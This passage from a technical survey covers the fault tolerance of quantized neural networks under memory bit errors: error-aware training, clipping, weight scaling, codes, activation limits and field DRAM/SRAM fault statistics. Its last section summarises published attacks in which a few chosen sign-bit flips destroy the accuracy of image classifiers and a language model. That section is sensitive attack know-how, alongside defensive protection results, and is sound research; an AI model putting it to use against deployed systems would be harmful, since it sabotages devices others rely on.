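The third measure is to flip bits during training. The method minimizes the expected value of

L(f(x; w̃), y) + L(f(x; w), y),

where f(x; w) is the network's output for input *x* with weights *w*, *y* is the right answer and *L* is the usual loss. The weights w̃ are a damaged copy of *w*. Each training step works as follows:

1. Clip the weights and convert them to integers.
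2. Run a batch of images through the intact network and compute the gradients.
3. Flip each stored bit with probability *p*, drawing new random flips every time.
4. Run the same images through the damaged network and compute the gradients again.
5. Add the two sets of gradients and use them to update the floating-point weights.

The loss still includes a term for the intact network so that accuracy without flips doesn't drop too much. The flips begin only after the loss has fallen below a threshold, because a network trained with them from the start may never learn anything. The second pass doubles the computation in training, but training took three times as long in practice, which Stutz and colleagues attribute to slow code for flipping bits.

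The table gives test errors on CIFAR-10, averaged over 50 random patterns of memory errors. "Clipping" means separate limits for each layer, except in the 3-bit network, which has one limit for all layers.

| Weights | Training | No flips | BER 0.5% | BER 1% | BER 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | Basic quantization, one range per layer | 4.36% | 24.76% | 72.65% | 87.40% |
| 8-bit | Robust quantization | 4.32% | 11.28% | 32.05% | 68.65% |
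| 8-bit | Robust quantization, clipping | 4.96% | 6.21% | 7.04% | 8.14% |
| 8-bit | Robust quantization, clipping, random errors | 4.62% | 5.62% | 6.36% | 7.02% |
| 4-bit | Robust quantization | 4.83% | 15.72% | 50.45% | 79.86% |
| 4-bit | Robust quantization, clipping | 4.63% | 6.15% | 7.34% | 8.70% |
| 4-bit | Robust quantization, clipping, random errors | 4.83% | 5.95% | 6.65% | 7.48% |
| 3-bit | Robust quantization, clipping, random errors | 5.57% | 6.68% | 7.38% | 8.08% |

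Clipping accounts for most of the improvement. Training with random errors adds less than one percentage point for 8-bit weights at a BER of 1%, and a little more at higher error rates. A manufacturer that wants to avoid the longer training could therefore use clipping alone.

### One operating point

At a BER of 1%, about 440,000 of the 44 million bits that store the classifier's 5.5 million INT8 weights are wrong. With all three measures, accuracy is 93.6%, compared with 95.6% for the ordinary 8-bit network at full voltage. Without bit flips, the loss would be only 0.3 percentage points, so the flips cause most of it. In return, each memory access takes about 30% less energy. A designer who accepts a lower error rate can save 20% and lose less than 0.8 points of accuracy.

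Switching to 4-bit weights lowers accuracy by only another 0.3 points at the same BER and halves the weight memory from 5.5 MB to 2.75 MB. On a small chip, the memory savings may matter more than the energy savings. SEC-DED would have added 0.7 MB to the 8-bit network without making it reliable at this BER.

These results assume that only the weights have errors. Accelerators often hold activations in the same SRAM, and these turned out to be more fragile. A BER of 0.5% in the activations alone raised the 8-bit network's test error to 19.8%. Stutz and colleagues also trained a network to tolerate errors everywhere, at 1% in the weights and 0.1% in the inputs and activations. Even with no bits flipped, its test error was 9.2%, about twice as high as before. Designers would do better to put the activations in memory with a separate, safer power supply.

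The type of normalization also affects how well a network tolerates errors. Many image classifiers use batch normalization, which relies on averages recorded during training that no longer fit once the weights contain errors. Group normalization computes its averages from the current input. With the same clipping limit and a BER of 1%, a network with group normalization had a classification error of 8.9%, compared with 18.3% for one with batch normalization. But replacing batch normalization in a ResNet-50 raised its classification error without bit flips from 3.7% to 6.8%.

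Networks tolerate fewer memory errors on harder tasks. A network with 2-bit weights misclassified only 0.9% of handwritten digits at a BER of 12.5%. With 100 classes of photographs, a BER of 0.1% raised the classification error by more than three percentage points, even with all three measures in place. On TinyImageNet, which is harder still, a BER of just 0.001% raised an ordinary network's classification error by more than seven points, and training with random bit errors improved on clipping by less than it did on CIFAR-10.

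### One chip's errors or random errors

Earlier methods trained each network on the measured errors of the chip that would run it. Because the same memory cells fail every time, the network can learn to compensate for their errors. Stutz and colleagues compared this approach with training on new random errors at every step.

| Trained on | Tested on | Error at BER 1% | Error at BER 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
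| One fixed pattern, BER 2.5% | The same pattern | 8.5% | 7.4% |
| One fixed pattern, BER 2.5% | Random patterns | 12.1% | 61.6% |
| Random patterns, BER 2% | Random patterns | 6.7% | 8.0% |

At the voltage it was trained for, the chip-specific network is slightly better. But its error rises when the BER falls to 1%, even though all the remaining wrong bits were also wrong during training. Presumably training adjusted the other weights to compensate for certain wrong bits, and this compensation does harm once those bits are correct. On one real chip, the error of a network trained without clipping at a BER of 0.63% rose from 10.8% to 85.8% when the BER dropped to 0.1%. A rise in voltage could therefore cause a device with such a network to fail.

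Training on a fixed pattern also means measuring every chip at every voltage and training a separate network for each. With random patterns, one network can serve all devices of the same model. Tests on two real chips support this. The network's error was 7.6% on the first chip at a BER of 2.75%, and 7.3% on the second at about 1.1%, although the second chip's bit errors lined up along columns and mostly turned 0s into 1s. The result was worse on a third chip, where the version from 2020 had an error of 12.4% at a BER of only 0.5%, slightly higher than with clipping alone. Manufacturers should therefore test some real chips before relying on the random error model.

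### LEAN and the weights that matter most

LEAN, the fine-tuning method that Rahaman and Bhunia published in October 2026, aims at the most sensitive weights directly. It estimates the damage from a sign-bit flip as the weight's gradient, ignoring its sign, times the distance the flip moves the weight. Fine-tuning then minimizes

L + λ × (P_tail + 100 × P_range),

where *L* is the usual loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty. P_tail is the average estimated damage of the most sensitive 1% of weights. P_range grows when weights lie beyond the 99th percentile of their layer, so it pulls in the outliers that set the INT8 scale.

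Rahaman and Bhunia tested the two penalties separately on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. They also flipped sign bits one at a time to check the estimates.

| Fine-tuning | Accuracy | Weights above the original sensitivity threshold | Average rise in loss, 100 worst flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 1.00% | 0.031 |
| P_tail only | 94.5% | 0.87% | 0.030 |
| P_tail only, ten times stronger | 94.1% | 0.35% | 0.031 |
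| P_range only | 95.1% | 0.13% | 0.012 |
| Both | 94.9% | 0.11% | 0.009 |

By the estimate, the stronger P_tail penalty alone appears to make the network almost three times safer, but real bit flips do as much damage as before. Most of the real improvement comes from shrinking outlier weights, a milder form of weight clipping. Like clipping, this does little when a layer's largest weights are close to the rest. In the first layer, where the largest weights are only 1.7 times the 99th percentile, 92% of the sensitive weights stayed above the threshold.

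The evidence on random errors is limited. Rahaman and Bhunia tested only one BER, 6%, on weights without check bits. A normal ResNet-18 with 80% of its weights exposed kept 88% accuracy, and a LEAN network with 95% exposed kept 94%. These results are hard to reconcile with those of Stutz and colleagues, who saw accuracy collapse in ordinary networks at a BER of 1.5%. At 6%, two weights in five contain a flip, and the typical error per weight is 36 INT8 steps, which is larger than nearly every weight in a ResNet-18. The results reportedly depend on which layers the errors occur in, so the flips may not have been spread evenly across the network.

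LEAN stores no extra parameters in an INT8 network. Its check bits, if the designer adds them, go into the low-order bits of insensitive weights. Its compact format, however, stores sensitive weights in 8 or 6 bits and the rest in 4 or 3, so it needs a map of each weight's width. The published size of 3.29 bits per weight leaves out this map, which would add 2 bits per weight, or about 1 bit after compression. With the compressed map included, the compact ResNet-50 takes about 4.29 bits per weight and has an accuracy of 77.2% on ImageNet, while a standard method that gives every weight 4 bits reaches 78.4% and needs no map. A coarser map, with one entry per block of weights, might reverse this result, but nobody has tested one.

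### Scaling the weights before storing them

Fuengfusin and Tamukoh (2024), in *Harden Deep Neural Networks Against Fault Injections Through Weight Scaling*, avoid retraining. They multiply all the weights in a layer by a constant before writing them to memory and divide by the same constant after reading them. The constant is

c = t / max|w|,

where *t* is just below the largest number the format can safely hold.

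The 8-bit format has a fixed range from −2 to about 1.98. If the largest weight in a layer is 0.5, flipping the top bit changes a weight by 2, four times the largest weight. Scaling the largest weight to t = 1.97 multiplies every weight in the layer by 3.94. The flip still changes the stored number by 2, but dividing by 3.94 reduces the error in the weight to 0.51. At a bit error rate of 10^-4, scaling raised the accuracy of an 8-bit ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 14.4% to 68.8%, compared with 72.3% without bit flips.

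An ordinary INT8 network gains nothing from this, because its scale factor already stretches each layer's weights across the full integer range. The results are better seen as a measure of how much that scale factor protects the network.

Scaling helps floating-point weights for a different reason. It brings the largest weights close to 2, where all the exponent bits except the top one are 1, so flipping any of those 1s only shrinks the weight. At a BER of 10^-3, scaling raised the accuracy of a 32-bit ResNet-50 from 4.8% to 53.8%. But this test assumed that the top exponent bit, whose errors do the most damage, never flips. A device would still have to protect that bit or force it to 0 in every weight.

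The method stores one constant per layer. At 32 bits each, the constants for the 21 layers of a ResNet-18 take up 84 bytes. These bytes need their own protection, since one wrong constant would rescale a whole layer. In networks with simple activation functions, the device can skip the separate divisions and divide only the final outputs. This lowered the accuracy of AlexNet, an older image classifier, from 56.6% to 54.1%, because the larger intermediate values left less precision.

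### Codes that run across a whole layer

In February 2026, Lu and colleagues published a real-number code that makes certain weighted sums of the network's weights equal zero. It also adds no weights, but unlike the other methods here, it can recover the original values after an error.

The redundancy limits the choice of weights. In their second test, on CIFAR-10, Lu and colleagues protected an output layer with 5,120 weights. They required each of its 512 columns to add up to zero and imposed another 500 random constraints. Together, these 1,012 constraints remove about a fifth of the layer's degrees of freedom. Accuracy still stayed close to the original 93.2%, and the repair worked with up to 210 wrong weights, or 4% of the layer.

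The repair program also needs the coefficients of the constraints. Each random constraint has one coefficient per weight, so 500 constraints on 5,120 weights require 2.56 million coefficients. Several layers can share one set, and a device could regenerate random coefficients from a short seed instead of storing them, but this would take time and working memory whenever it repairs a layer. On a microcontroller, the working memory is a bigger obstacle than permanent storage.

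### Limits on activations

Other methods leave the weights unchanged and limit the effect of errors on later layers. Ranger, a 2021 method by Zitao Chen, Guanpeng Li and Karthik Pattabiraman, runs sample data through the error-free network and records the range of each layer's activations. During inference, the device replaces any value outside this range with the nearest limit. If a flipped exponent bit turns an activation into 10^36 and the recorded maximum is 12, the next layer receives 12.

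A single limit is loose for most of a layer. If one neuron normally reaches 12 and another never exceeds 2, a fault can push the second neuron to 12 without triggering the limit. Later methods therefore give each neuron its own limit, but these limits take up memory. The CIFAR-10 classifier that Stutz and colleagues used has 13 convolutional layers, whose outputs come to 640,256 values per image. With one byte per limit, the storage would be:

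| Limits | Number | Storage | Share of the INT8 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per layer | 13 | 13 bytes | 0.0002% |
| One per channel | 4,544 | 4.5 KB | 0.08% |
| One per neuron | 640,256 | 640 KB | 11.6% |

Storing one limit per neuron takes almost as much memory as SEC-DED, which has an overhead of 12.5%, and the limits don't correct errors. If stored as 32-bit numbers, they would take nearly half as much memory as the weights. Bit flips can also corrupt the limits. One limit per channel looks like a reasonable compromise, since all positions in a channel share the same filter.

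INT8 networks already have a limit for each layer, because the processor clamps every result. Ranger's layer limits are therefore mainly useful for floating-point networks.

### Pruned and adversarially trained networks

Clipping makes a network robust by spreading its work over more weights. Pruning removes the smallest weights to save memory, which leaves the work to fewer weights and so might make the network more fragile. Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, tested this on a small digit recognizer. They also used adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify images altered slightly to fool it. After pruning and retraining, they set randomly chosen weights to zero.

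| Weights pruned | Accuracy without faults | Accuracy with 40% of remaining weights zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.4% | 70.4% ± 31.1 |
| 20% | 98.4% | 80.9% ± 13.8 |
| 40% | 98.3% | 93.6% ± 1.4 |
| 60% | 98.4% | 89.1% ± 7.0 |
| 80% | 98.3% | 72.4% ± 17.0 |

The moderately pruned networks did best, but each figure is the average of only five runs, and the standard deviation is as large as 31 points. The study therefore provides no good evidence that pruning helps or hurts.

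Adversarial training appeared to make the network less tolerant of faults. Once more than about 20% of the weights were zeroed, its accuracy fell faster than that of a normally trained network. Training a network to resist altered images evidently does not make it robust to memory errors. But a zeroed weight is a mild fault compared with a flipped sign bit, and recognizing digits is an easy task, so the result may not carry over to larger INT8 networks.

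### Objections and replies

Many device makers use networks that someone else trained and may not have the training data. Random bit error training and LEAN need that data. Scaling and real-number codes work without it, but scaling does little for INT8, and real-number repair is slow. Clipping also has to happen during training, but Stutz and colleagues found that it still works if the manufacturer converts the weights to integers afterwards. A supplier could therefore clip its networks once, and its customers could quantize them as they like.

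Another objection is that training provides no guarantee like that of SEC-DED. Stutz and colleagues offer a statistical one. With 10,000 test images and a million random error patterns, the network's true average error rate is at most 4.1 percentage points above the measured one, with a probability of 99%. They ran this test on three networks at a BER of 1%. The network trained with clipping and random errors had an error rate of 6.7%. Its standard deviation between patterns was 0.15 points, compared with 6.35 points for the network with robust quantization alone. This is good evidence that random errors affect different devices about equally if the network has learned to tolerate them. But the bound applies only to errors that follow the tested distribution, not to flips that an attacker chooses. It also covers only the average error rate, so it can't rule out a wrong answer on a particular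 image.

Damaged weights also stay damaged, so soft errors accumulate, but they would take extremely long to make the network fail. At 1,000 FIT per megabit, the classifier's 44 million bits would have one flip every 2.6 years, and reaching a BER of 0.1% would take more than 100,000 years. A network that can handle undervolting can therefore easily tolerate particle strikes on its weights.

The 32-bit numbers in an INT8 network are a more immediate problem. Stutz and colleagues converted biases and normalization parameters to the same narrow format as the weights, so their results don't cover the 32-bit biases that most INT8 networks contain. A device with error-tolerant weights would still have to protect its biases, because Abumandour found that a single bit flip in a 32-bit number can ruin a network.

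Training a network to tolerate errors doesn't detect them. Under ISO 26262, a car's memory needs a mechanism that detects dangerous faults, so it would need one in addition to the training. Signatures could detect these faults in memory that runs at full voltage. In undervolted memory, some bits are always wrong, so every check would raise an alarm.

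## Which faults occur, where, and how often

Each protection method assumes certain faults, and much of the disagreement between designers comes from differences in those assumptions. RADAR's designers planned for about ten bit flips in a whole network, all chosen by an attacker. Stutz and colleagues trained networks to tolerate one wrong bit in a hundred. *SANAI* covers rates up to about one in eight, but mainly in selected layers. A method that does well under the faults it was designed for may fail under others, so a designer can't rank the methods without knowing which faults the device will have.

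### How long soft errors take to add up

A rate of 1,000 FIT per megabit means a thousand flips per billion hours per million bits, so each bit flips about once in 10^12 hours. If nothing rewrites the memory, the BER after *t* hours is roughly t × 10^-12. The last column of the table applies this to the 1.73 MB MCUNet classifier.

| BER | Time to reach it through soft errors alone | Wrong bits in the classifier |
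|---|---|---|
| 10^-10 | 4 days | 0.001 |
| 10^-8 | 1.1 years | 0.1 |
| 10^-6 | 114 years | 14 |
| 10^-4 | 11,400 years | 1,400 |
| 0.1% | 114,000 years | 14,000 |
| 1% | 1.1 million years | 140,000 |
| 12% | about 16 million years | 1.7 million |

The classifier would accumulate two or three bit flips in twenty years of service. Guan and colleagues found that INT8 image classifiers only start to lose noticeable accuracy at a bit error rate of about 10^-4. Neutrons are roughly 300 times as common at an airliner's cruising height as at sea level, but even there, reaching that rate would take almost 40 years of continuous flight.

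Experiments at bit error rates of 0.1% to 12% therefore apply to undervolted SRAM, where designers accept a rate of 1% to save energy, or to worn or defective cells. They do not apply to particle strikes on working memory.

Mubarik and colleagues did not measure the 1,000 FIT on a chip but assumed it, based on a 2005 review by Robert Baumann. Even if the real rate were a hundred times higher, reaching a BER of 10^-4 would still take over a century.

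### Eight megabytes, and a million devices

Mubarik and colleagues applied this rate to an 8 MB SRAM with several kinds of protection. The last row uses a different model, in which the less important bits run at low voltage.

| Protection | Uncorrected errors (FIT) | Mean time between them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64,000 | 1.8 years |
| SEC-DED on every bit | about 0.004 | 28.5 million years |
| SEC-DED on all but the two lowest bits of each BF16 number | about 0.006 | 19.0 million years |
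| Three-tier code | about 0.005 | 22.8 million years |
| Three-tier code, low-order bits at a BER of 10^-4 | about 127 | about 900 years |

The third row must leave out flips in the unprotected bits, which make up two of every sixteen bits and would add 8,000 FIT. Mubarik and colleagues evidently exclude these flips because they consider them harmless. The errors in the last row also do little damage, because they are mostly cases where the decoder flips a correct mantissa bit.

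For SEC-DED, a rate of 0.004 FIT would match a memory that writes corrected words back about every two months, which leaves little time for a second strike on the same codeword. Weights may go much longer without being rewritten. Over ten years without a rewrite, the average rate would be about 0.24 FIT, sixty times higher but still negligible.

A single device would have one flip in 1.8 years, but a million such devices would have 64 flips an hour in total. With SEC-DED, the million devices together would have one uncorrected error in about 28 years.

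Most of those flips would do no harm, but some would land in the 32-bit biases and normalization parameters, where a single flip can ruin an INT8 network. These parameters take up 10.6 KB in the MobileNetV1 that Abumandour tested. Across a million devices storing that network in unprotected SRAM, about two flips a day would hit them. If the devices never reloaded these parameters, about 750 would be running with a damaged one after a year, without having reported a fault.

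Memory errors already disrupt large computing clusters. Ko and colleagues cite a 54-day training run at Meta on 16,384 GPUs, in which uncorrectable memory errors caused 72 interruptions. The cluster averaged one interruption every 18 hours, or only one every 34 years per GPU.

### What data centres have measured

The field data come from data centres, where servers log the errors that their memory corrects. Server DRAM is a poor proxy for the LPDDR, flash and embedded SRAM of edge devices, so the data are more useful for identifying the kinds of fault than for estimating their rates.

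Ko and colleagues compare memory error rates in two fleets. ByteDance's servers, with ordinary DDR4 memory, had 0.07 errors per device per month. Huawei's accelerators had 35 per device per month, about 500 times as many, in HBM2, a high-bandwidth memory made of stacked DRAM chips.

The DDR4 figure originally comes from *From Correctable Memory Errors to Uncorrectable Memory Errors* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which mainly studied which corrected errors are a sign of worse ones to come. The HBM2 figure originally comes from *Removing Obstacles before Breaking Through the Memory Wall* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which reports 466 million corrected errors in over 60,000 stacks over 27 months. With eight chips per stack, that is about 36 per chip per month, which is probably the source of the 35.

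All 466 million errors came from 10,817 memory cells in 808 stacks, and each of these cells returned a wrong bit 43,000 times on average. Almost 99% of all stacks had no corrected errors, so hardly any chip had an error rate close to the average of 35 a month.

HBM2 and DDR4 look much more alike if we count faults instead of errors. If every HBM2 stack ran for the whole period, 808 faulty stacks correspond to about 680 FIT per stack, or 85 FIT per chip. *Corrigendum to: A Systematic Study of DDR4 DRAM Faults in the Field* (Beigi, Cao and colleagues, 2024) gives 72 and 96 FIT per chip for DDR4 from two manufacturers. The HBM2 figure is low because some stacks had more than one fault, but new faults seem to appear at broadly similar rates in the two memories. The 500-fold gap in errors has more to do with how often the machines read their bad cells than with how often new faults appear.

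If the DDR4 chips held 8 gigabits each, a common size, their rate would be about 0.01 FIT per megabit, a hundred-thousandth of the 1,000 FIT per megabit that Mubarik and colleagues assume for SRAM. Llama-3.2-1B's weights, about 2 GB in BF16, would fill two such chips, which together would have one fault every 600 to 800 years. SRAM cells hold less charge than DRAM cells, so a higher rate is plausible, but the SRAM figure was assumed rather than measured on an edge chip.

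### Faults that come back

Beigi and colleagues also sorted the DDR4 faults by how they behave over time. An intermittent fault comes and goes in the same place. The rates below, in FIT per chip, are calculated from their totals and percentages.

| | Manufacturer A | Manufacturer B |
|---|---|---|
| Likely transient | 28 | 27 |
| Intermittent | 32 | 46 |
| Potentially permanent | 12 | 24 |
| **All faults** | **72** | **96** |
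| Faults that SEC-DED can't correct | 17 | 23 |

Chips from manufacturers A and B have almost the same rate of transient faults. They differ in the faults that come from the chips themselves, which make up 61% of the total for A and 72% for B. B's chips also failed more often early in life, so a longer test before sale might have caught some of these faults.

Methods that repair weights by reloading them don't help against stuck cells. With an intermittent fault, the reload seems to work, but the error returns later. A sensible rule would be to reload once, then move the group of weights to a different address if the same place fails again.

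About 23% of the faults affected more than one bit, often part of a row or column. In Buch's figures for LPDDR5X, which edge devices use, multi-bit and addressing errors make up a similar share, 30% of the failure rate. SEC-DED makes uncorrected errors 16 million times rarer in the particle-strike model but only about four times rarer in the DDR4 data. Servers can use a stronger code called Chipkill, which spreads each codeword over many chips and can rebuild the data of a failed one. Beigi and colleagues put its uncorrectable error rate at zero. An edge device with one or two DRAM chips has too few to spread a codeword this way.

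Corrected errors are also poor predictors of serious ones. Wu and colleagues trained a program to predict serious HBM2 errors from earlier corrected ones. It caught 15% of the serious errors, and 78% of its alarms were false. After a serious error, the next one in the same part of the chip followed within an hour in 83% of cases. Gu, Gu and colleagues studied over 80,000 HBM units in AI training platforms and likewise found that errors come in bursts and that prediction from past errors works poorly.

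### How many errors an unprotected network stands

Ko and colleagues flipped random bits in three unprotected BF16 networks. The INT8 results from Guan and colleagues and from Abumandour are included for comparison.

| Network | Format | Where the flips landed | BER at which failures begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BF16 | Weights and activations | 10^-10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | BF16 | Weights and activations | 10^-10 |
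| ResNet-50 | BF16 | Weights and activations | 10^-8 |
| ResNet-18 | INT8 | Weights | about 10^-4 |
| DS-CNN (spoken keywords) | INT8 | All stored parameters | about 10^-4 |

ResNet-50's accuracy hardly changed at a bit error rate (BER) of 10^-9. At 10^-8, some runs collapsed while most stayed reasonably accurate, and at 10^-7 most runs collapsed. Flips in the top exponent bit alone can explain this pattern. ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, and the chance that the top exponent bit flips in at least one of them is 2.5% at a BER of 10^-9, 22% at 10^-8 and 92% at 10^-7.

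Soft errors matter much more for BF16 weights than for INT8 weights, which have no exponent. If ResNet-50's BF16 weights were in SRAM at 1,000 FIT per megabit, one of their top exponent bits would flip every 4.6 years on average. An INT8 classifier would take thousands of years to reach the bit error rate at which its accuracy suffers. Nearly all trained weights are smaller than 2 in magnitude, so their top exponent bit should be 0. Clearing that bit on every read would remove most of the difference between the formats without any check bits.

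The language models' figures are harder to apply to stored weights. At a bit error rate of 10^-10, a run of Llama-3.2-1B would contain about 16 flips in the top exponent bits of activations, but an average of only 0.1 in those of weights. Weights alone would probably survive a bit error rate about ten times higher.

Mubarik and colleagues found networks to be far more robust. In all 16 of their models, quality stayed within 1% when one number in 10,000 had a random flipped bit. For 16-bit numbers, that is a BER of about 6 × 10^-6, about 60,000 times the rate at which Ko's language models began to fail. Where the flips occurred may explain part of the difference. In language models, Mubarik and colleagues mostly damaged attention scores, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier word. The next step turns these scores into shares between 0 and 1, so even an enormous wrong score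 can only direct attention to the wrong word. But the two studies remain hard to reconcile, because in ResNet-50 Mubarik and colleagues flipped bits in the outputs of convolutional layers, which have no such limit.

### When the trusted memory is the faulty one

RADAR and HASHTAG assume that errors occur in DRAM, so they keep their signatures in on-chip SRAM. Stutz and colleagues assume that errors occur in SRAM, because designers lower its voltage. If both assumptions hold for the same chip, the signatures can be corrupted as well as the weights.

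If either bit of a stored RADAR signature flips, the signature no longer matches, and the device sets a group of correct weights to zero at every check. The flip can also hide a real error: if the stored S_B bit has flipped and a sign bit in the group then flips, the stored and computed signatures can match again, and the device uses the damaged weight.

At a bit error rate *p*, the share of groups with a wrong signature is

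1 − (1 − p)² ≈ 2p,

whatever the group size. For ResNet-18 with groups of 512, there are 22,812 signatures.

| State of the SRAM | Wrong signatures | Healthy weights set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years of soft errors at 1,000 FIT per megabit | 0.004 | 2 on average |
| BER 10^-4 | 4.6 | 2,300 (0.02%) |
| BER 10^-3 | 46 | 23,000 (0.2%) |
| BER 10^-2 | 454 | 232,000 (2%) |

At full voltage, a device would raise a false alarm of this kind about once in 2,500 years, so trusting the SRAM is reasonable. But at a bit error rate of 1%, the device would discard 2% of the network before it found any real errors.

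HASHTAG reacts more drastically. If a bit in a stored hash flips, the layer fails every check and the device reloads a model that had no errors. The reload doesn't repair the hash, so the alarm returns. A wrong entry in the 256-byte lookup table has nearly the same effect, because a large layer uses every entry many times. For ResNet-18, the hashes and tables take up 514 bytes. At a BER of 10^-4, they have a 34% chance of containing at least one wrong bit, and at a BER of 1% they would contain about 41 wrong bits.

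Protecting RADAR's 5.6 KB of signatures with SEC-DED would add only 0.7 KB. The code would suffice at a bit error rate of 10^-4, but at 1%, more than a hundred of the 713 codewords would contain two or more errors, which SEC-DED cannot correct. A chip with undervolted SRAM therefore needs a few kilobytes of memory at full voltage to store reference values such as these signatures.

RADAR checks weights as they arrive from DRAM, so even reliable signatures would miss errors that weak cells in undervolted SRAM introduce later. Weights that stay in such memory need a strong code or a network trained to tolerate errors.

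### Uniform, clustered, local and permanent faults

Most experiments give every bit the same independent chance of flipping. This is a fair model of many undervolted SRAMs, although their faulty cells stay the same from one read to the next and sometimes line up along columns. It's a poorer model of DRAM. In the HBM2 data, half of the faulty banks (sections of a memory chip) had errors in a single cell, 29% had them mainly along columns, and 5% mainly along rows.

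Ko and colleagues measured how much the fault model matters by putting a billion random faults of each type into 256-bit blocks of memory and recording the results for three of the methods.

| Fault | Weight nulling | Value-aware parity | RangeGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bit | Detects all | Corrects all | Handles all |
| Two neighbouring bits | Misses 25% | Corrects all | Handles all |
| Up to 16 bits | Misses 50% | Corrects 0.2%, detects nearly all the rest | Handles all |
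| Up to 32 bits | Misses 75% | Corrects almost none, detects nearly all | Handles all |
| Whole block | Misses nearly all | Detects all | Detects nearly all |

"Handles" here means either restoring a number's range or ignoring a change within that range. Value-aware parity is the better choice for isolated bit flips because it restores the exact bits, but it can only detect a 16-bit fault, not correct it. Weight nulling misses half of 16-bit faults because a scrambled weight passes its parity check half the time. A 32-bit fault damages two weights, and weight nulling detects both only a quarter of the time.

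For their accuracy tests, Ko and colleagues used a mix in which 79% of the flipped bits came from 32-bit faults. Single-bit faults made up about a tenth of all faults, compared with 77% in the DDR4 data. The two figures are compatible because the mix describes memory that already corrects single-bit flips inside the chip, so the errors that leave the chip are mostly multi-bit clusters. A designer who adds SEC-DED outside an LPDDR chip with internal correction uses extra storage to protect against errors that the chip has already removed.

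Other studies restrict the faults in ways that favour their methods. *SANAI* mostly keeps errors out of the layers that hold its check bits. Debnath and colleagues leave out permanent faults. Their method assigns each layer to one of two accelerators, so in a real device its benefit depends on how often each accelerator fails. They also state the fault rate per 16-bit number, with exactly one flip in each affected number, so a fault rate of 1% corresponds to a BER of about 0.06%.

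The number of trials matters as well.

| Study | Faults | Where | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangarikar and Merkel | Random weights set to zero | Digit recognizer | 5 per setting |
| Guan and colleagues | Uniform | INT8 weights | 10 per BER |
| Stutz and colleagues | Uniform, fixed for each chip | Mostly weights of 8 bits or fewer | 50 patterns per BER |
| Ko and colleagues | Uniform and clustered | BF16 weights and activations | 100 per BER |
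| Mubarik and colleagues | Single, clustered and stuck bits | Mostly intermediate results | Over 870 runs in total |
| Abumandour | 32 random flips | 32-bit parameters | 1,000 per network |

If a network does not fail in any of *n* trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence). This limit is about 3% for 100 trials and, calculated exactly, 26% for ten.

Ten trials are enough when each contains thousands of small errors, because the results then hardly differ, but too few when a single flip can decide the outcome. In Ko's tests with flips only in the top exponent bit, at a BER of 10^-12, one of 100 runs of Llama-3.2-1B collapsed. Ten runs would miss a failure that rare about nine times out of ten.

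### Measurements that would settle the ranking

A manufacturer could measure the soft-error rate of its own SRAM fairly easily. If the rate is 1,000 FIT per megabit, a thousand devices with 8 MB each would show about 47 flips a month, so two months of counting would give the rate to within about 10%. A neutron beam test would give an estimate in hours. DRAM faults are harder to measure by monitoring devices. At the rates that Beigi and colleagues found, a thousand chips would have one fault in 14 to 19 months, so the manufacturer would need logs from a large fleet.

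The devices should also record where each error occurs and whether it returns after they rewrite the correct value. This would show how many wrong bits fall into the same codeword and how many faults a reload can fix. If nearly all errors are isolated and transient, few schemes are likely to improve on SEC-DED, and for INT8 networks the version that stores its check bits inside the weights gives the same protection without extra storage. If a quarter of the faults affect several bits, as in DDR4, SEC-DED has much less of an advantage over signatures with a clean copy in flash, or over codes like RangeGuard's that correct whole groups of bits.

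For undervolted SRAM, the manufacturer needs to know the bit error rate (BER) at each voltage and temperature for a good sample of chips. It also needs to know whether bits flip from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, and where in the memory the flips occur. If the BER is above about 0.1%, the remaining options are strong error-correcting codes on the most significant bits of each weight and networks trained to tolerate errors.

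Nobody has tested all the methods on the same INT8 network with faults recorded from the same memory. Replaying those faults a thousand times for each method would give a better comparison than more tests with uniform random bit flips.

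## When someone chooses which bits to flip

Random bit flips rarely reduce an INT8 network's accuracy by much. Li and colleagues cite earlier tests in which 100 random flips lowered accuracy by less than 1%. When an attacker chooses the bits, about ten flips can reduce ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet from about 70% to 0.18%. The network has about 93 million weight bits, so ten flips give a bit error rate of about 10^-7, a thousand times lower than the rate at which INT8 classifiers usually start to lose accuracy. A defence that handles a high rate of random errors may therefore fail against a few deliberate ones.

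### Why a few sign bits matter so much

Flipping the sign bit of any INT8 weight changes it by 128 steps, so the damage depends on the weight's gradient, which is tiny for most weights. Only one random flip in eight hits a sign bit, and the errors from random flips partly cancel. An attacker can choose flips that all push the output the wrong way.

In floating-point formats, a sign flip changes a weight by twice its size, so large weights are the obvious targets.

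### Choosing the bits without data

Gradient-based attacks need sample inputs and many passes through the network. In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025) needed neither and chose which sign bits to flip from the stored weights alone. Flipping two of them reduced ResNet-50's accuracy by 99.8%. Of 48 ImageNet classifiers, 43 lost more than 60% of their accuracy after ten flips, and larger networks were no safer than small ones. In many of the same classifiers, even 100,000 random sign flips had no consistent effect.

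On 50 mathematics problems, two chosen sign flips reduced the accuracy of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a language model with about 30 billion weights, from 78% to zero, while 27 random ones left it at 70%. Keeping the training data secret thus does not protect a model from an attacker who can read and change its weights.

The findings apply most directly to floating-point weights. Galil and colleagues also report INT8 results, including a 99.4% loss in ResNet-50 after one flip, but they treat a flip as changing *w* to −*w*. In two's complement, turning 97 (01100001) into −97 (10011111) takes seven flips. Flipping only the sign bit gives −31, so the INT8 counts may not apply to memory that stores weights this way.

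A designer can use the same ranking to choose which sign bits to protect. Galil and colleagues tested this approach against the standard gradient-based attack, averaging the relative loss of accuracy over attacks with one to ten flips.

| Network | No protection | 0.001% of weights protected | 1% of weights protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 88.9% | 58.8% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 93.9% | 39.1% | 1.3% |
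| ViT-B/16 | 82.3% | 40.5% | 0.2% |
| MobileNetV2 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 44.3% |

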